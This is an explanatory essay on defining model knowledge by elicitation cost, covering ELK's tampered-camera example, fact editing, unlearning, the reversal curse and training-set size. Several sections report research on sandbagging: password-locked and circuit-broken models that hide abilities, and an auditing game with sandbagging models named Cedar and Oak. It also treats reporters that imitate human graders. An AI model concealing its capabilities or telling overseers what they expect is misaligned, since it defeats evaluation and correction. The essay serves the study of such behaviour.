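# Units and thresholds for defining what a model knows by the cost of eliciting it

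## What a definition by elicitation cost has to specify

Elicitation cost is the amount of resources needed to get a trained AI model to answer a class of questions correctly using what it already holds. Under one proposed definition, a model knows the answers if this cost is low enough. The models are mostly large language models, which are neural networks whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Developers set these numbers in stages. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the model is trained to predict general text. Fine-tuning then trains it further on a smaller dataset, for instance to follow instructions or refuse certain requests.

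The proposal responds to a gap between what a model outputs and the information it contains. For "cheaply enough" to have a meaning, the definition must specify a unit of cost and a maximum.

### The tampered camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, gives the best-known statement of the gap. It describes a vault that guards a diamond. A model called the predictor takes in a camera recording and a planned sequence of actions, and outputs the video it predicts the camera will show next. A search procedure runs many action sequences through the predictor and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences protect the diamond, but others tamper with the camera so that it still shows the diamond after the diamond is gone. To predict that video correctly, the predictor has to track the tampering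 somewhere in its computation, but it outputs only the video, in which the diamond looks safe.

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training such a model to report what it knows about events off screen. An obvious first attempt is to add a second output, the reporter, which shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in words. People train the reporter on situations simple enough for them to label with confidence, but two different kinds of reporter fit those labels equally well. A "direct translator" puts the predictor's picture of the world into human terms, while a "human simulator" answers with what a person watching the video would believe. The two give different answers only in the cases that matter, where the tampering is too clever for people to notice.

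There is some evidence of the same gap in real models. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites work in which models estimate whether their own answers are correct, in which a model's internal activity predicts whether a claim is true even when the text is misleading, and in which researchers recover truth-related information from that activity without labels. The paper concludes that relevant knowledge is often present before outputs reliably express it. But each finding depends on the procedure used, and asking a model for its confidence takes much less work than searching its internal activity. Whether knowledge counts as present therefore depends on how much work someone is willing to do to elicit it.

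### Informal criteria and two cost limits

A solution to ELK must never give an answer that the model unambiguously "knows" is worse than another. Christiano and colleagues say plainly that they have no formal definition of that word. They work with informal criteria. To show that a model gave a bad answer A while knowing a better answer A′, a critic should describe a case with roughly these features:

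- The question is about something real outside the model, call it Z, and A and A′ differ widely.
- Z has observable effects that people approximately understand.
- The model can predict how people talk about Z, and would answer correctly where people could estimate Z themselves.
- Getting Z right matters to the loss, the measure of error that training pushes down.
- Some feature of the model's computation tracks Z robustly, and the model gets a lower loss because of it.
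- On the input at hand, that feature makes the model's outputs score much better in the real world, where A′ is right, than they would in a world where A was.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* does not treat these as necessary conditions and offers no way to test them on an arbitrary model. It ultimately relies on human judgment to decide whether a model knows something. It describes this as unsatisfying but workable, because every ELK proposal examined by then had failed in cases where hardly anyone would dispute that the model knew. This approach is reasonable for finding counterexamples, but it is much less helpful to someone who wants to measure what a particular model knows.

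Under these criteria, the predictor knows about the tampering because its predictions depend on the tampering and are better for it, regardless of how hard it is to get that fact into words. The problem statement separately limits computation. A solution has to train the question-answering model with a "similar amount of computation" to the original, and the finished model has to run in similar time.

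These limits apply to the solution, not to the definition of knowledge. Suppose extracting a fact takes a thousand times the computation used in the original training. Under the criteria, the model could still know the fact, and the extraction method would have failed. A definition by elicitation cost makes the limit part of the definition, so a model does not know a fact that takes this much computation to extract.

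Christiano and colleagues give an example that shows the difference. It is set in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by three simple rules. Their predictor models the world cell by cell, while the people in that world see only coarse counts of live cells and think in terms of objects that move, flicker or sit still. A direct translator has to contain the cell pattern of every object, so its size grows in proportion to the number of cells in the patterns. The predictor needs none of these patterns, since the rules already cover them. A small model can therefore make excellent use of a fact that is laborious to translate. By the criteria, the predictor knows where the objects are, but under a strict enough limit on the translator's size, it does not. In an easier case they mention, a single neuron represents whether the diamond is in the room, and the two approaches agree because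 reading that neuron is enough.

### The general form

Written out in full, the definition has four things to fill in besides the model M and the class of questions Q:

A model M knows the answers to a set of questions Q if and only if some procedure p in the permitted set P has cost(p, M) ≤ b, counted in unit u, and M's accuracy under p on held-out questions from Q is at least δ.

The class of questions Q might be "who is the mother of this public figure?" or "did the camera show what happened?". Elicitation cost is defined for a class because a procedure that always outputs "yes" can correctly answer any single question whose answer is "yes" without eliciting anything from the model.

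The permitted set P contains the procedures an investigator may use, such as writing a prompt, showing worked examples, fine-tuning the weights, training a small add-on, reading internal activity, or sampling many answers and taking a vote. The definition must also specify what is off limits, such as a search engine. Because it requires only that "there is a procedure", the best procedure in P counts even if nobody has found it. Without a further rule, that would be a prompt that happens to list all the test answers. The investigator must therefore choose the procedure without seeing those answers, and the definition must specify whether failed attempts count towards the cost.

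The unit u is what the cost is measured in, such as labelled examples or bits, and the budget b is the highest cost at which an answer still counts as known. Much of the disagreement described below is about u and b.

The performance bar δ is the accuracy that the elicited answers must reach. It must be clearly higher than the accuracy of guessing, which is 50% on balanced yes-or-no questions and close to zero when the answer is a name. The number of held-out questions, whose answers were not in the data used for elicitation, also matters. With 100 independent questions and a true accuracy of 90%, the measured accuracy has a standard error of three percentage points, so a score of 88% is only weak evidence that the true accuracy is below a 90% bar.

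With the other slots fixed, the elicitation cost C(M, Q, δ) is the smallest cost of any permitted procedure that reaches the bar, and the model knows Q exactly when C ≤ b. A larger budget b or a lower bar can only add to what the model knows. One procedure that succeeds within the budget proves that the model knows Q. However many procedures fail, a better one might still have worked, so a claim that the model does not know Q nearly always means that nobody has yet elicited it within that budget.

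### Paying once and paying every time

The ELK problem statement limits both extra training, which is a one-off cost of setting up the elicitation, and running time, which is a cost of every answer. If the set-up costs F and each answer costs v, then n answers cost F + nv in total, or F/n + v each.

Dividing the set-up cost F by the number of questions n can make even a set-up as costly as pretraining look negligible, although the investigator may have built most of the ability during that set-up. In the opposite case, F is near zero and all the cost is in v, as when a model needs no fine-tuning but must work for a month on each question. Separate budgets for F and v distinguish these cases, which a single budget on the total does not. The ELK problem statement in effect uses separate budgets.

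### Why there has to be a budget

Elicitation gets a model to answer using information it already holds, while teaching supplies information it lacked. The two can look identical from the outside, since both may consist of fine-tuning on labelled examples followed by a test. With no limit on cost, the definition counts the answers produced by either one as knowledge. For example, someone could run all of pretraining on a network with random weights, call it the "elicitation procedure", and conclude that the random network already knew French.

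Held-out questions prevent the investigator from simply teaching the model the test answers, but they don't prevent the investigator from teaching it a rule. A model that has learned to conjugate French verbs from examples will pass on verbs that weren't in those examples, whether or not it knew any French beforehand. In this case, only a limit on cost can distinguish eliciting knowledge from teaching it, and only if eliciting takes less of the chosen unit than teaching does.

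If the budget were zero, a model would know only what it outputs immediately when asked, so it would not count as knowing about the tampered camera. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) describes a long line of research with a similar standard, which credits a model with a fact if it correctly completes a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is". The paper points out that a model may answer Berlin there and Hamburg when the wording changes. Even a zero budget therefore needs a rule about which wordings it allows.

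### Definitions without a cost

Fierro and colleagues adapt five philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models, and none of them accounts for the cost of eliciting an answer. The definitions are based on true belief, justification, knowledge as a basic state that resists analysis, intellectual virtue, and correct prediction. As a result, under their true-belief definition, a model knows a proposition only if it also believes everything that follows from it, however long the derivation. Few finite systems would know much by that standard. The prediction-based definition is less strict because it requires only relevant consequences, and only with some probability.

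*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, June 2026) gives a formal treatment of ELK itself. It mostly uses the term "belief" and keeps "knowledge" in its everyday sense. It represents an agent's beliefs as a causal model of the world, a network of variables with probabilities attached. An honest answer to a question about a variable is the value that the agent's model makes most probable, given its observations.

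The authors do not take cost into account. They mention that one agent might infer more than another because it has more compute, but they set this possibility aside and assume that every agent makes optimal use of its model. Under that assumption, a conclusion that takes a century to compute counts the same as one that takes a second. Their definition of a training strategy includes an objective, a way of sampling data and an algorithm, and likewise puts no limit on any of them.

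Their main theorem still matters for a definition by cost. Suppose the people or systems grading the answers make no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations. Then a training strategy that is indifferent between equally capable agents may produce one that reproduces the graders' judgments instead of reporting its own beliefs. The theorem gives no probability for this, and it does not cover strategies that favor the honest agent on other grounds. But more data from the same training situations would not remove the ambiguity, so a larger budget would not help. If the held-out questions all come from situations that people can grade, a human simulator passes the test as easily as a direct translator.

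*Two Challenges for ELK*, a post on the Alignment Forum, discusses the related difficulty of telling a model's beliefs apart from its other representations. For instance, a procedure with a low elicitation cost might read out what the model expects a person to think about the diamond. The low cost shows that the information is accessible, but the general form of the definition does not determine whether the model itself takes that information to be true.

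### An example model and its units

Units are easier to compare using one example model, whose figures here are made up for illustration. It has 7 billion parameters and was pretrained on 2 trillion tokens, the words and word fragments that such models divide text into.

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Processing a token takes about two FLOP per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. This gives the usual rule of thumb for training compute, 6 × parameters × tokens:

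6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²² FLOP.

In a gradient step, the model processes a batch of examples, and the training algorithm calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, then shifts the parameters to lower the loss. With batches of 4 million tokens, the example model's pretraining takes 500,000 steps.

A bit is the information needed to settle a choice between two equally likely options. Picking one name out of 1,000 equally likely names takes about 10 bits.

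Suppose an investigator fine-tunes this model on 1,000 labelled questions of 100 tokens each, in batches of 10, where every label is one of those 1,000 names. The one-off cost can be stated as 1,000 labelled examples, 100 gradient steps, 4.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP (one twenty-millionth of pretraining), or at most about 10,000 bits of labels. These figures all describe the same fine-tuning run, so a budget that looks strict in one unit may be lax in another. Each later answer of 100 tokens takes about 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP, so the total running cost overtakes the one-off cost after 3,000 answers.

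### Five cases

Five kinds of question recur as tests of any proposed unit and budget. The verdict on each depends on how the slots are filled.

1. The model gives poor answers to a bare question but good ones once the prompt shows the expected format. It might continue a list of quiz questions with more quiz questions, until a few solved examples make clear that an answer should follow.
2. The model used to answer, and later training suppressed the answers. After pretraining it would explain how a certain lock works, for example, and after fine-tuning it refuses or claims ignorance.
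3. The model holds facts in one direction only. Its training text stated that A's mother is B, and it completes that sentence correctly, but it fails when someone names B and asks whose mother she is.
4. The answers follow from what the model holds, but only by a long calculation. The standard example is factoring a 100-digit number that is the product of two large primes. The number fixes its factors completely, and the model can describe methods for finding them.
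5. The questions concern a company that somebody invented after training ended: its founder, its products, the street where it has its office. Nothing in the training text mentions the company, and the details are arbitrary, so the model cannot work them out from anything else it holds.

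## Single facts and classes of questions

Teaching a model a single fact takes about as little effort as eliciting it, so no workable limit on effort can separate a fact the model already knew from one it was just taught.

### The cost of a single fact

Suppose an investigator wants a budget for one fact that is large enough for eliciting it but too small for teaching it.

1. Beyond simply asking, the least the investigator can spend is one labelled example or one gradient step.
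2. If that example states the fact, a few gradient steps are enough to teach it to a model that never held it.
3. Counting in bits leaves no more room. The answer to a yes-or-no question holds at most one bit, and each name in the earlier fine-tuning example about ten.
4. A budget of one example, a few dozen steps or ten bits therefore already covers teaching.

The second step is an empirical claim, and the evidence for it comes from fact editing, which changes a model's weights so that it gives a new answer about one subject. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced an early method called ROME. It treats one middle layer of the network as a lookup table, in which an internal pattern for the subject (the key) retrieves a pattern for what the model has stored about it (the value). ROME gets the key by running the subject's name through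 the model, searches for a value that makes the model output the new answer, in at most 20 optimization steps, and writes the pair into the layer with a single calculation. An edit takes about two seconds on GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

Meng and colleagues tested 7,500 false statements such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". Before editing, the model rated the false answer as more likely than the true one in 22.2% of cases. It did so in every case after editing with ROME, and also after ordinary fine-tuning of one layer on each statement separately. Both methods also scored above 99% on a second dataset with a stricter test, where the new answer had to be the model's top choice.

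Rewording the question doesn't expose the installed facts either, since the model still favored the false answer on 96.4% of paraphrases after ROME and on 87.9% after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning did damage answers about related subjects that should have stayed the same. On those, the model favored the correct answer 40.4% of the time, down from 78.1%. ROME kept that rate at 75.4%, so even a rule against side effects would not make it hard to teach a single fact.

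### Whether installed facts behave like known ones

A defender of single facts could say that a model knows a fact only if it gives the right answer, uses the fact in related reasoning and sticks to it when challenged. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested this by implanting 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. One was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They asked the model to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, had a second model argue against the claim over four turns, and checked whether the model's internal activity represented the claim as true.

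The results depended on how they had implanted the claim. After direct edits to its weights, the model often failed to apply the claim to related tasks. With a persuasive prompt, it did apply the claim but tended to abandon it when challenged. Fine-tuning on machine-generated documents written as if the claim were true produced beliefs that mostly passed both tests, except when the claim contradicted basic science, as an inverse-cube law of gravity does.

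Facts taught with little training are therefore often shallower than facts the model already knows, and requiring depth increases the amount of training needed. Slocum and colleagues typically needed 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. That is far more than one example, but their facts were detailed stories that mostly contradicted what the model had learned, and a plain new fact might need less. Even 5 million tokens is only one part in 400,000 of the hypothetical example model's 2 trillion pretraining tokens.

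Depth also doesn't reliably show where a fact came from. In a smaller model, the researchers searched for any linear pattern in its internal activity that would separate implanted falsehoods from true statements. They caught most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, including every false claim about events after the model's training data ended. Testing depth also involves many questions about a fact's consequences, so it measures a class of questions rather than a single fact.

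### Eliciting with some facts and testing on others

An investigator testing a class of questions can hold some of the facts out of the elicitation. If the facts are independent, correct answers to the held-out questions have to come from the model. The conclusion about the class then applies to each held-out fact, and the investigator can repeat the test with different splits until every fact has been held out.

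Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, built a test of this kind for unlearning, which tries to make a model forget selected information. Their standard for complete removal involves no cost at all. If Y is the answer to a question and U(θ) is the set of weights after unlearning, the information is gone only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Had the World Health Organization been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, the weights after unlearning should not be predictably different.

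Nobody can compute this directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it. They applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B, retrained the model on 628 of the questions targeted for unlearning, and tested it on 157 others. For facts from pretraining, the retrained model reached at least 88% of the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. Most of the information was still in the model, as in case 2, where later training suppressed the answers.

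The test works only if learning some members doesn't help with the rest. To check this, Deeb and Roger took a model that had never seen their dataset of invented people's birthdays and retrained it on some of the birthdays. It scored at most 31.2% on the held-out ones, where guessing among the four options would give 25%. Facts about the invented company in case 5 should behave the same way, because learning the founder's name doesn't help a model guess the street. Skills are harder to split, and Deeb and Roger note that they could not easily test whether a model had lost the ability to code, because practice on some coding problems helps with others.

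A failed test, like any failed elicitation, does not show that the information is gone. If unlearning hid each fact in a separate part of the network, retraining on some facts might not uncover the others.

Plain inheritance can also count facts as known when the model gets them wrong, up to one in ten for a class that passes a 90% bar. A stricter rule requires the class to pass and the model to get the particular fact right while that fact is held out.

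### Memorized facts that fail the test

A model can reproduce a fact word for word and still fail to answer a held-out question about it. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, with six details per person, including birth date, university and employer. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about half the people and tested them on the other half.

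When each person had one biography, with the details always in the same order, the model memorized the text almost perfectly but correctly answered only 9.7% of the held-out questions. With five differently worded and shuffled biographies per person, it correctly answered 96.6%. Larger models, longer pretraining and many fine-tuning settings did not fix the low accuracy when each person had only one biography.

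The reason lies in how the model stored the details. Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read each detail from the model's internal activity at different points in the biography. With one biography per person, the classifiers could barely predict the employer until the word just before it, when accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The model had tied the employer to the preceding text rather than to the person's name. With varied biographies, the classifiers could read all six details soon after the name.

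If we define knowledge by elicitation cost, the model with one biography per person knows how to continue the biographies, but as far as this fine-tuning shows, it doesn't know the answers to questions about the people. An investigator could still try having the model recite a whole biography and then pick out the employer, which would raise the elicitation cost per answer.

Allen-Zhu and Li raised accuracy on one group of people from 4.4% to 86.8% by adding a second group of 100,000 people with varied biographies to pretraining, while keeping the original group's biographies the same. The extra biographies changed how the model stored everyone's details during pretraining. A better choice of elicitation examples alone doesn't explain the gain, because the result was nearly the same when they fine-tuned on questions about half of the original group instead.

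Some failures to answer are much easier to repair. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) describes models that learned facts about capitals but could not produce them when given a list-style prompt. The researchers measured the difference between a model's internal state on prompts ending in "is" and its state on prompts ending in a colon, using placeholder text with no information about capitals. Adding this difference to the model's state on the failing prompts raised accuracy from zero to 92.1%. The same adjustment worked in other factual domains. Since the adjustment contained none of the answers, they must have come from the model.

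### Facts stored in one direction

In Case 3, a model can name A's mother but fails when asked whose mother B is. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this failure in *The Reversal Curse*. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) recounts that they fine-tuned models on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Given only the description, the models were no more likely to produce the right name than random words.

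The usual explanation is that training on "A is B" rewards the model for predicting B after A, but never for predicting A after B. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the problem persists even with trillions of training tokens, because so many facts are rare. Also training on reversed text improves the results considerably.

Researchers disagree about whether the reverse fact is missing or just hard to recall. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that models answer a reversed question only if they were trained to predict the entity it asks for. Their measurements of internal activity suggest that these models store the two directions as separate entries. ROME's edits also work in only one direction, so changing both takes two edits. If this is right, a model trained in one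 direction has no reverse entry to elicit.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) favors the other view. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of facts when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. But when the researchers gave the models several possible answers to choose from, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models they compared. They conclude that models hold the association in both directions but fail to recall it in one.

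The multiple-choice result is inconclusive, because a model could check each option in the forward direction. If asked whose mother B is, it could retrieve each listed person's mother and choose the person whose mother is B. Real facts, unlike those about the invented celebrities, may also appear in both directions somewhere in the pretraining data.

Forward checking can find the answer even without a reverse entry. With four options, it takes about four checks. With no options and 10,000 possible children, an investigator could ask 10,000 forward questions and look for B among the answers. So whether the model knows the reversed fact depends on whether the class of questions supplies options and on how many forward questions the budget allows per answer.

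### How the choice of class changes the verdict

The main objection to measuring classes is that every fact belongs to many of them. Suppose the model correctly names Ngerulmud as the capital of Palau in every test, the performance bar is 90%, and the budget is 30 labelled examples. The results below are made up for illustration.

| Class | Held-out questions | Correct | Accuracy | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
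| Capital cities | 180 | 171 | 95% | known |
| Facts about small states | 270 | 108 | 40% | unknown |

Palau's capital counts as known in the first class and unknown in the second, even though the model and its answer are the same. The stricter rule doesn't help, because the second class still fails. Suppose 27 of the questions about small states ask for capitals and the model gets 25 of them right, or 93%. Then the other questions, about things like highest points and election dates, have pulled the average down.

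One reply is to fix the classes before testing. This stops an investigator from choosing a class to get the verdict they want, but two investigators could still fix different classes in good faith. They could agree to group questions that ask for the same kind of fact in the same form, since the biography and reversal experiments show that both can affect the result. A question about Palau's capital would then belong with questions about other capitals. But capitals of famous countries are probably easier than those of obscure ones. Splitting the class further leaves fewer questions in each part, and enough splitting leads back to single facts. With 27 questions and a true accuracy of 90%, the standard error is already about six percentage points.

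Even when the class is fixed, the result can depend on which facts are in it. In an early version of the birthday dataset, Deeb and Roger accidentally included a few names more than once, with different birthdays. With that version, retraining recovered the forgotten birthdays. After they replaced the duplicates, retraining no longer recovered most of the forgotten birthdays for two of the three unlearning methods.

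Requiring agreement across several classes only works with a list of acceptable classes. If every possible class has to pass, the model counts as knowing almost nothing, because anyone can group Palau's capital with 99 facts about the invented company. If one passing class is enough, anyone can make a fact about that company count as known under plain inheritance by grouping it with 99 famous facts. Agreement is a useful check when the list is short and fixed in advance. A split verdict is then a sign that at least one class mixes easy and hard questions.

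The remaining option is to accept the relativity and report it, for example by saying that the model knows Palau's capital as a capital city, at a 90% bar, with 30 examples. This is accurate and enough for many measurements, such as comparing two unlearning methods on the same questions. It is less satisfactory for the tampered camera, where people want to know about one scene. If 50 of 1,000 test scenes involve hidden tampering, a human simulator that misses all 50 but gets the other 950 right scores 95% and passes. Under plain inheritance, the model then counts as knowing about the tampering in all 50 scenes. The stricter rule or a separate class for tampered scenes would catch this, but both need correct labels for the scenes that people cannot judge.

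## Labelled examples as the unit

A labelled example is a question paired with its correct answer. When the answer is a worked solution, researchers often call it a demonstration. With examples as the unit, the elicitation cost of a class of questions Q is

N(M, Q, δ) is the smallest n for which some permitted procedure, given n labelled examples from Q, brings M's accuracy on held-out questions to at least δ.

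If simply asking is enough, N is zero.

Labelled examples are easy to count, and their number reflects how much an overseer has to supply. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) let their testers train a model on at most sixteen demonstrations per task, to mimic people who can write only a few by hand. The count also doesn't depend on model size. The same hundred examples can be used to train a model with 7 billion parameters or one with 70 billion, although training the larger model takes ten times the compute.

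### Abilities that researchers hid on purpose

A failed elicitation on an ordinary model is inconclusive, so researchers sometimes hide an ability themselves. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the good answers without the password. These models are a version of case 2, where later training suppressed the answers, and their accuracy with the password is a known ceiling for elicitation.

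Their main models had about 7 billion parameters, and the number of examples they needed varied by task.

| Task | Problems in the dataset | Examples needed to recover most of the hidden accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | often one |
| Mathematics | 12,500 | often one |
| Explaining the error in a piece of code | 3,726 | gains leveled off after a few, below the ceiling |
| Multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) | 15,439 | a few hundred |

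Except on multiple-choice questions, 512 examples were not much better than four. Training on examples from one area of mathematics also restored accuracy in the others, even when each area had its own password.

Elicitation fell short of the ceiling when the demonstrations matched the model poorly. On the error-explaining task, Greenblatt and colleagues closed the gap by replacing the reference explanations with ones from the strong model that the locked model had learned to imitate. Demonstrations from Llama 7B, a weaker model, raised accuracy above Llama 7B's own but often left it far below the ceiling, however many they used.

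In a toy task, very small models trained from scratch with the lock needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those that got it through later fine-tuning. Abilities that nobody hid on purpose may be harder to bring out than locked ones, because the researchers had trained the locked models to perform well on the tasks they then tested.

Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, hid abilities more robustly with a method based on circuit-breaking, which disrupts a model's internal activity on chosen inputs. On multiple-choice questions, prompting still recovered the hidden ability from both password-locked and circuit-broken models. Steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the internal activity, did not. On code generation, only fine-tuning recovered the ability from the circuit-broken model.

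Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) retested these two kinds of model in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*. They compared standard methods with their own, which trains only a few attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. They select the heads whose links to related heads weaken most when the model underperforms. The table gives accuracy for the versions built on a base Mistral model. Fine-tuning results are shown as the average and spread of five trials.

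| Method | Password-locked | Circuit-broken |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the model's answer | 57.0% | 60.8% |
| Five examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 26.8% |
| Fine-tuning all weights on a few demonstrations | 28.2% ± 17.1 | 58.4% ± 2.3 |
| Training only the selected heads on a few demonstrations | 52.3% ± 1.0 | 57.1% ± 3.2 |

With a bar of 55%, N is zero for both models, because writing the start of the answer takes no examples. An investigator who tried only ordinary fine-tuning would have concluded that the circuit-broken model had the knowledge and the password-locked one did not, or the reverse if they had tried only five examples in the prompt. A count from any single method is therefore an upper limit on N.

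### Training on one correct demonstration

The audit by Taylor and colleagues, a project of the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested how much a single example can achieve. One team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging, or concealing part of their ability. Both were versions of Llama 3.3 70B that imitated a model with 8 billion parameters unless the prompt contained a trigger. Cedar underperformed on many tasks, and Oak only on a set of hacking exercises. A second team had to work out which models were sandbagging.

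Prompting mostly misled the second team. When the rules later allowed training, the team took one transcript of a stronger model solving a task, trained the model on it for many passes, and kept the version that gained most on the evaluation. This always raised Cedar's accuracy above its level with the password. Oak gained about 35 percentage points on the hacking exercises, although the team ran that test only after the game ended.

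Some models that were not sandbagging also improved. A benign model called Baobab gained 10 points on difficult science questions, as did an unmodified Llama 3.1 8B on a set of reasoning tasks. Oak gained much more than the 13 points that its trigger unlocked. Taylor and colleagues conclude that one-example training is better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it.

Under a definition by elicitation cost, a gain in a benign model isn't necessarily a false alarm. The model may have had the answers all along, as in case 1, where a bare question fails to elicit them. The Llama 3.1 8B result fits this reading, since a single coding transcript produced the same 10-point gain on the reasoning tasks as a transcript from those tasks, and it is hard to see how the coding transcript could have taught the model to answer them. The extra 22 points for Oak are more ambiguous, because a demonstration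 of a hacking exercise can also teach useful steps.

In tic-tac-toe, models clearly did learn from the single example. Most rose to nearly 100% after training on one game, because the opponent played the same way in the "held-out" games and the model could repeat the moves it had seen. Needing only one example is evidence of prior knowledge only if the held-out questions differ enough from that example.

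### The dispute over small training sets

Ordinary models have no password that reveals their best performance, so researchers disagree about what a small number of examples shows. *LIMA* (2023) reports that answers from a model fine-tuned on about 1,000 carefully chosen examples tended to be preferred to those from Alpaca 65B, which was fine-tuned on 52 times as much data. It proposes the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use. *LIMO* (2025) extends the "less is more" argument to reasoning.

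In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following and multi-step questions. Accuracy P kept rising with the number of examples D, roughly as a power law, P ∝ D^(1/b), where b is a constant fitted to each model and task. On the mathematics and multi-step questions, about 100 examples were enough to fix most formatting errors, but reasoning errors kept falling as the number of examples grew.

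They also compared two versions of Llama 3 8B, one fine-tuned on the LIMA dataset and the other on 1,000 school mathematics problems. On a mathematics test, the LIMA version got 14.7% right and the mathematics version 46.5%. But GPT-4o, used as a judge, preferred the LIMA version's responses in 84.4% of cases and the mathematics version's in 0.24%. Whether 1,000 examples are enough to meet a threshold can therefore depend on whether the threshold measures preference or accuracy.

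Even when everyone measures accuracy, the choice of threshold δ has a large effect on the number of examples needed. If accuracy P is proportional to D^(1/b), where D is the number of examples, then the number needed to reach δ grows as δ^b. The mathematics version reached 46.5% with 1,000 examples. If b were 5, a value made up for illustration, reaching 93% would take 32,000.

| Performance bar | Examples needed |
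|---|---|
| 30% | about 110 |
| 46.5% | 1,000 |
| 60% | about 3,600 |
| 80% | about 15,000 |

With a budget of 1,000 examples, this model counts as knowing school mathematics if the bar is 45% but not if it is 60%. The same curve can show both a large gain from the first hundred examples and a large further gain from the next ten thousand.

In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) trace the dispute over this hypothesis to undefined terms such as "knowledge". They write that critics of the hypothesis assume a model that already has the knowledge should reach its best performance very easily. Their own definition is based on how much it takes to reach a stated level of performance. They see no principled way to pick a single pair of budget and performance threshold, so they study the whole trade-off. An investigator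 counting labelled examples can do the same by publishing accuracy at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 examples and letting readers apply their own threshold.

A full curve still doesn't show where the later gains come from. Raghavendra and colleagues allow that extra training may improve a model's reasoning, which would be teaching, or help it apply the reasoning it already has, which would be elicitation. The curve would rise in both cases.

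Low counts are ambiguous in the same way. In another experiment, they wrote questions about 100 news events that happened after Llama 3 8B's pretraining cutoff. They trained a version of the model, already fine-tuned on multi-step questions, on one direct question per event. Its accuracy on follow-up questions, such as who the father of a chart-topping singer is, rose from 27% to 55%. The follow-up questions were new, but each depended on a fact in the training set, so the model had learned much of what it needed from the 100 examples.

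### Examples of unequal value

A single letter and a long worked solution each count as one example. This probably explains much of the difference in how many examples each task needed in the password-locked experiments. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that multiple-choice questions needed more because a written-out answer is more informative and harder to memorize. With a limit of 50 examples, the coding ability would have counted as known and the exam ability as unknown, though the researchers had locked both with passwords.

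Sometimes one example is enough because it settles whether the model should answer properly or imitate the weak model. The benefit may not depend on the example's answer being correct, since training on a few of the weak model's answers slightly raised accuracy on two of the four tasks.

An investigator can even out differences between examples within a class by drawing them at random and averaging over many draws. Differences between classes remain, so a count of 5 examples for essays and 300 for multiple choice still doesn't show which ability was easier to elicit. The investigator could count tokens of answer text instead, but a long answer can be mostly filler.

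Random draws can also miss the examples that matter. In the earlier tampered-camera illustration, 5% of the scenes had hidden tampering. Ten random scenes would include no tampering about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). Training on such a sample would give the model no reason to report what it tracks instead of what a person would see. Drawing a fixed share from each kind of scene would again need labels that people can't supply.

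An average can also hide failed runs. When Niyigaba and colleagues told Qwen3-32B to underperform and then fine-tuned all its weights on correct demonstrations, its accuracy on exam questions averaged 63.6% over five trials, with a spread of 19 points. That average passes a 60% threshold, but an investigator with time for only one run could easily get a result below it. The definition therefore has to state whether the threshold applies to the average, the best run or, say, nine runs in ten.

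### Dependence on the method

Greenblatt and colleagues got their single-demonstration results by training on the same example for 256 to 1,024 passes. With only three passes, they might have needed many more demonstrations. Niyigaba and colleagues prompted Mistral-24B to underperform and found that four demonstrations with their method beat sixteen with ordinary fine-tuning. Their method reduced the number of demonstrations needed by at least a factor of four, although the model and its knowledge were the same.

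The count also treats an example shown in the prompt like one used for training. The model has to process a prompt example again for every answer, while training happens once. The two can also have very different effects. When Qwen3-32B and Mistral-24B were both instructed to underperform, five examples in the prompt raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on exam questions by about 46 points but lowered Mistral-24B's by nearly 9. Greenblatt and colleagues trained their exam model to give weak answers even after seeing a correct example in the prompt. Adding more prompt examples might not help such a model at all, but a few hundred training examples do.

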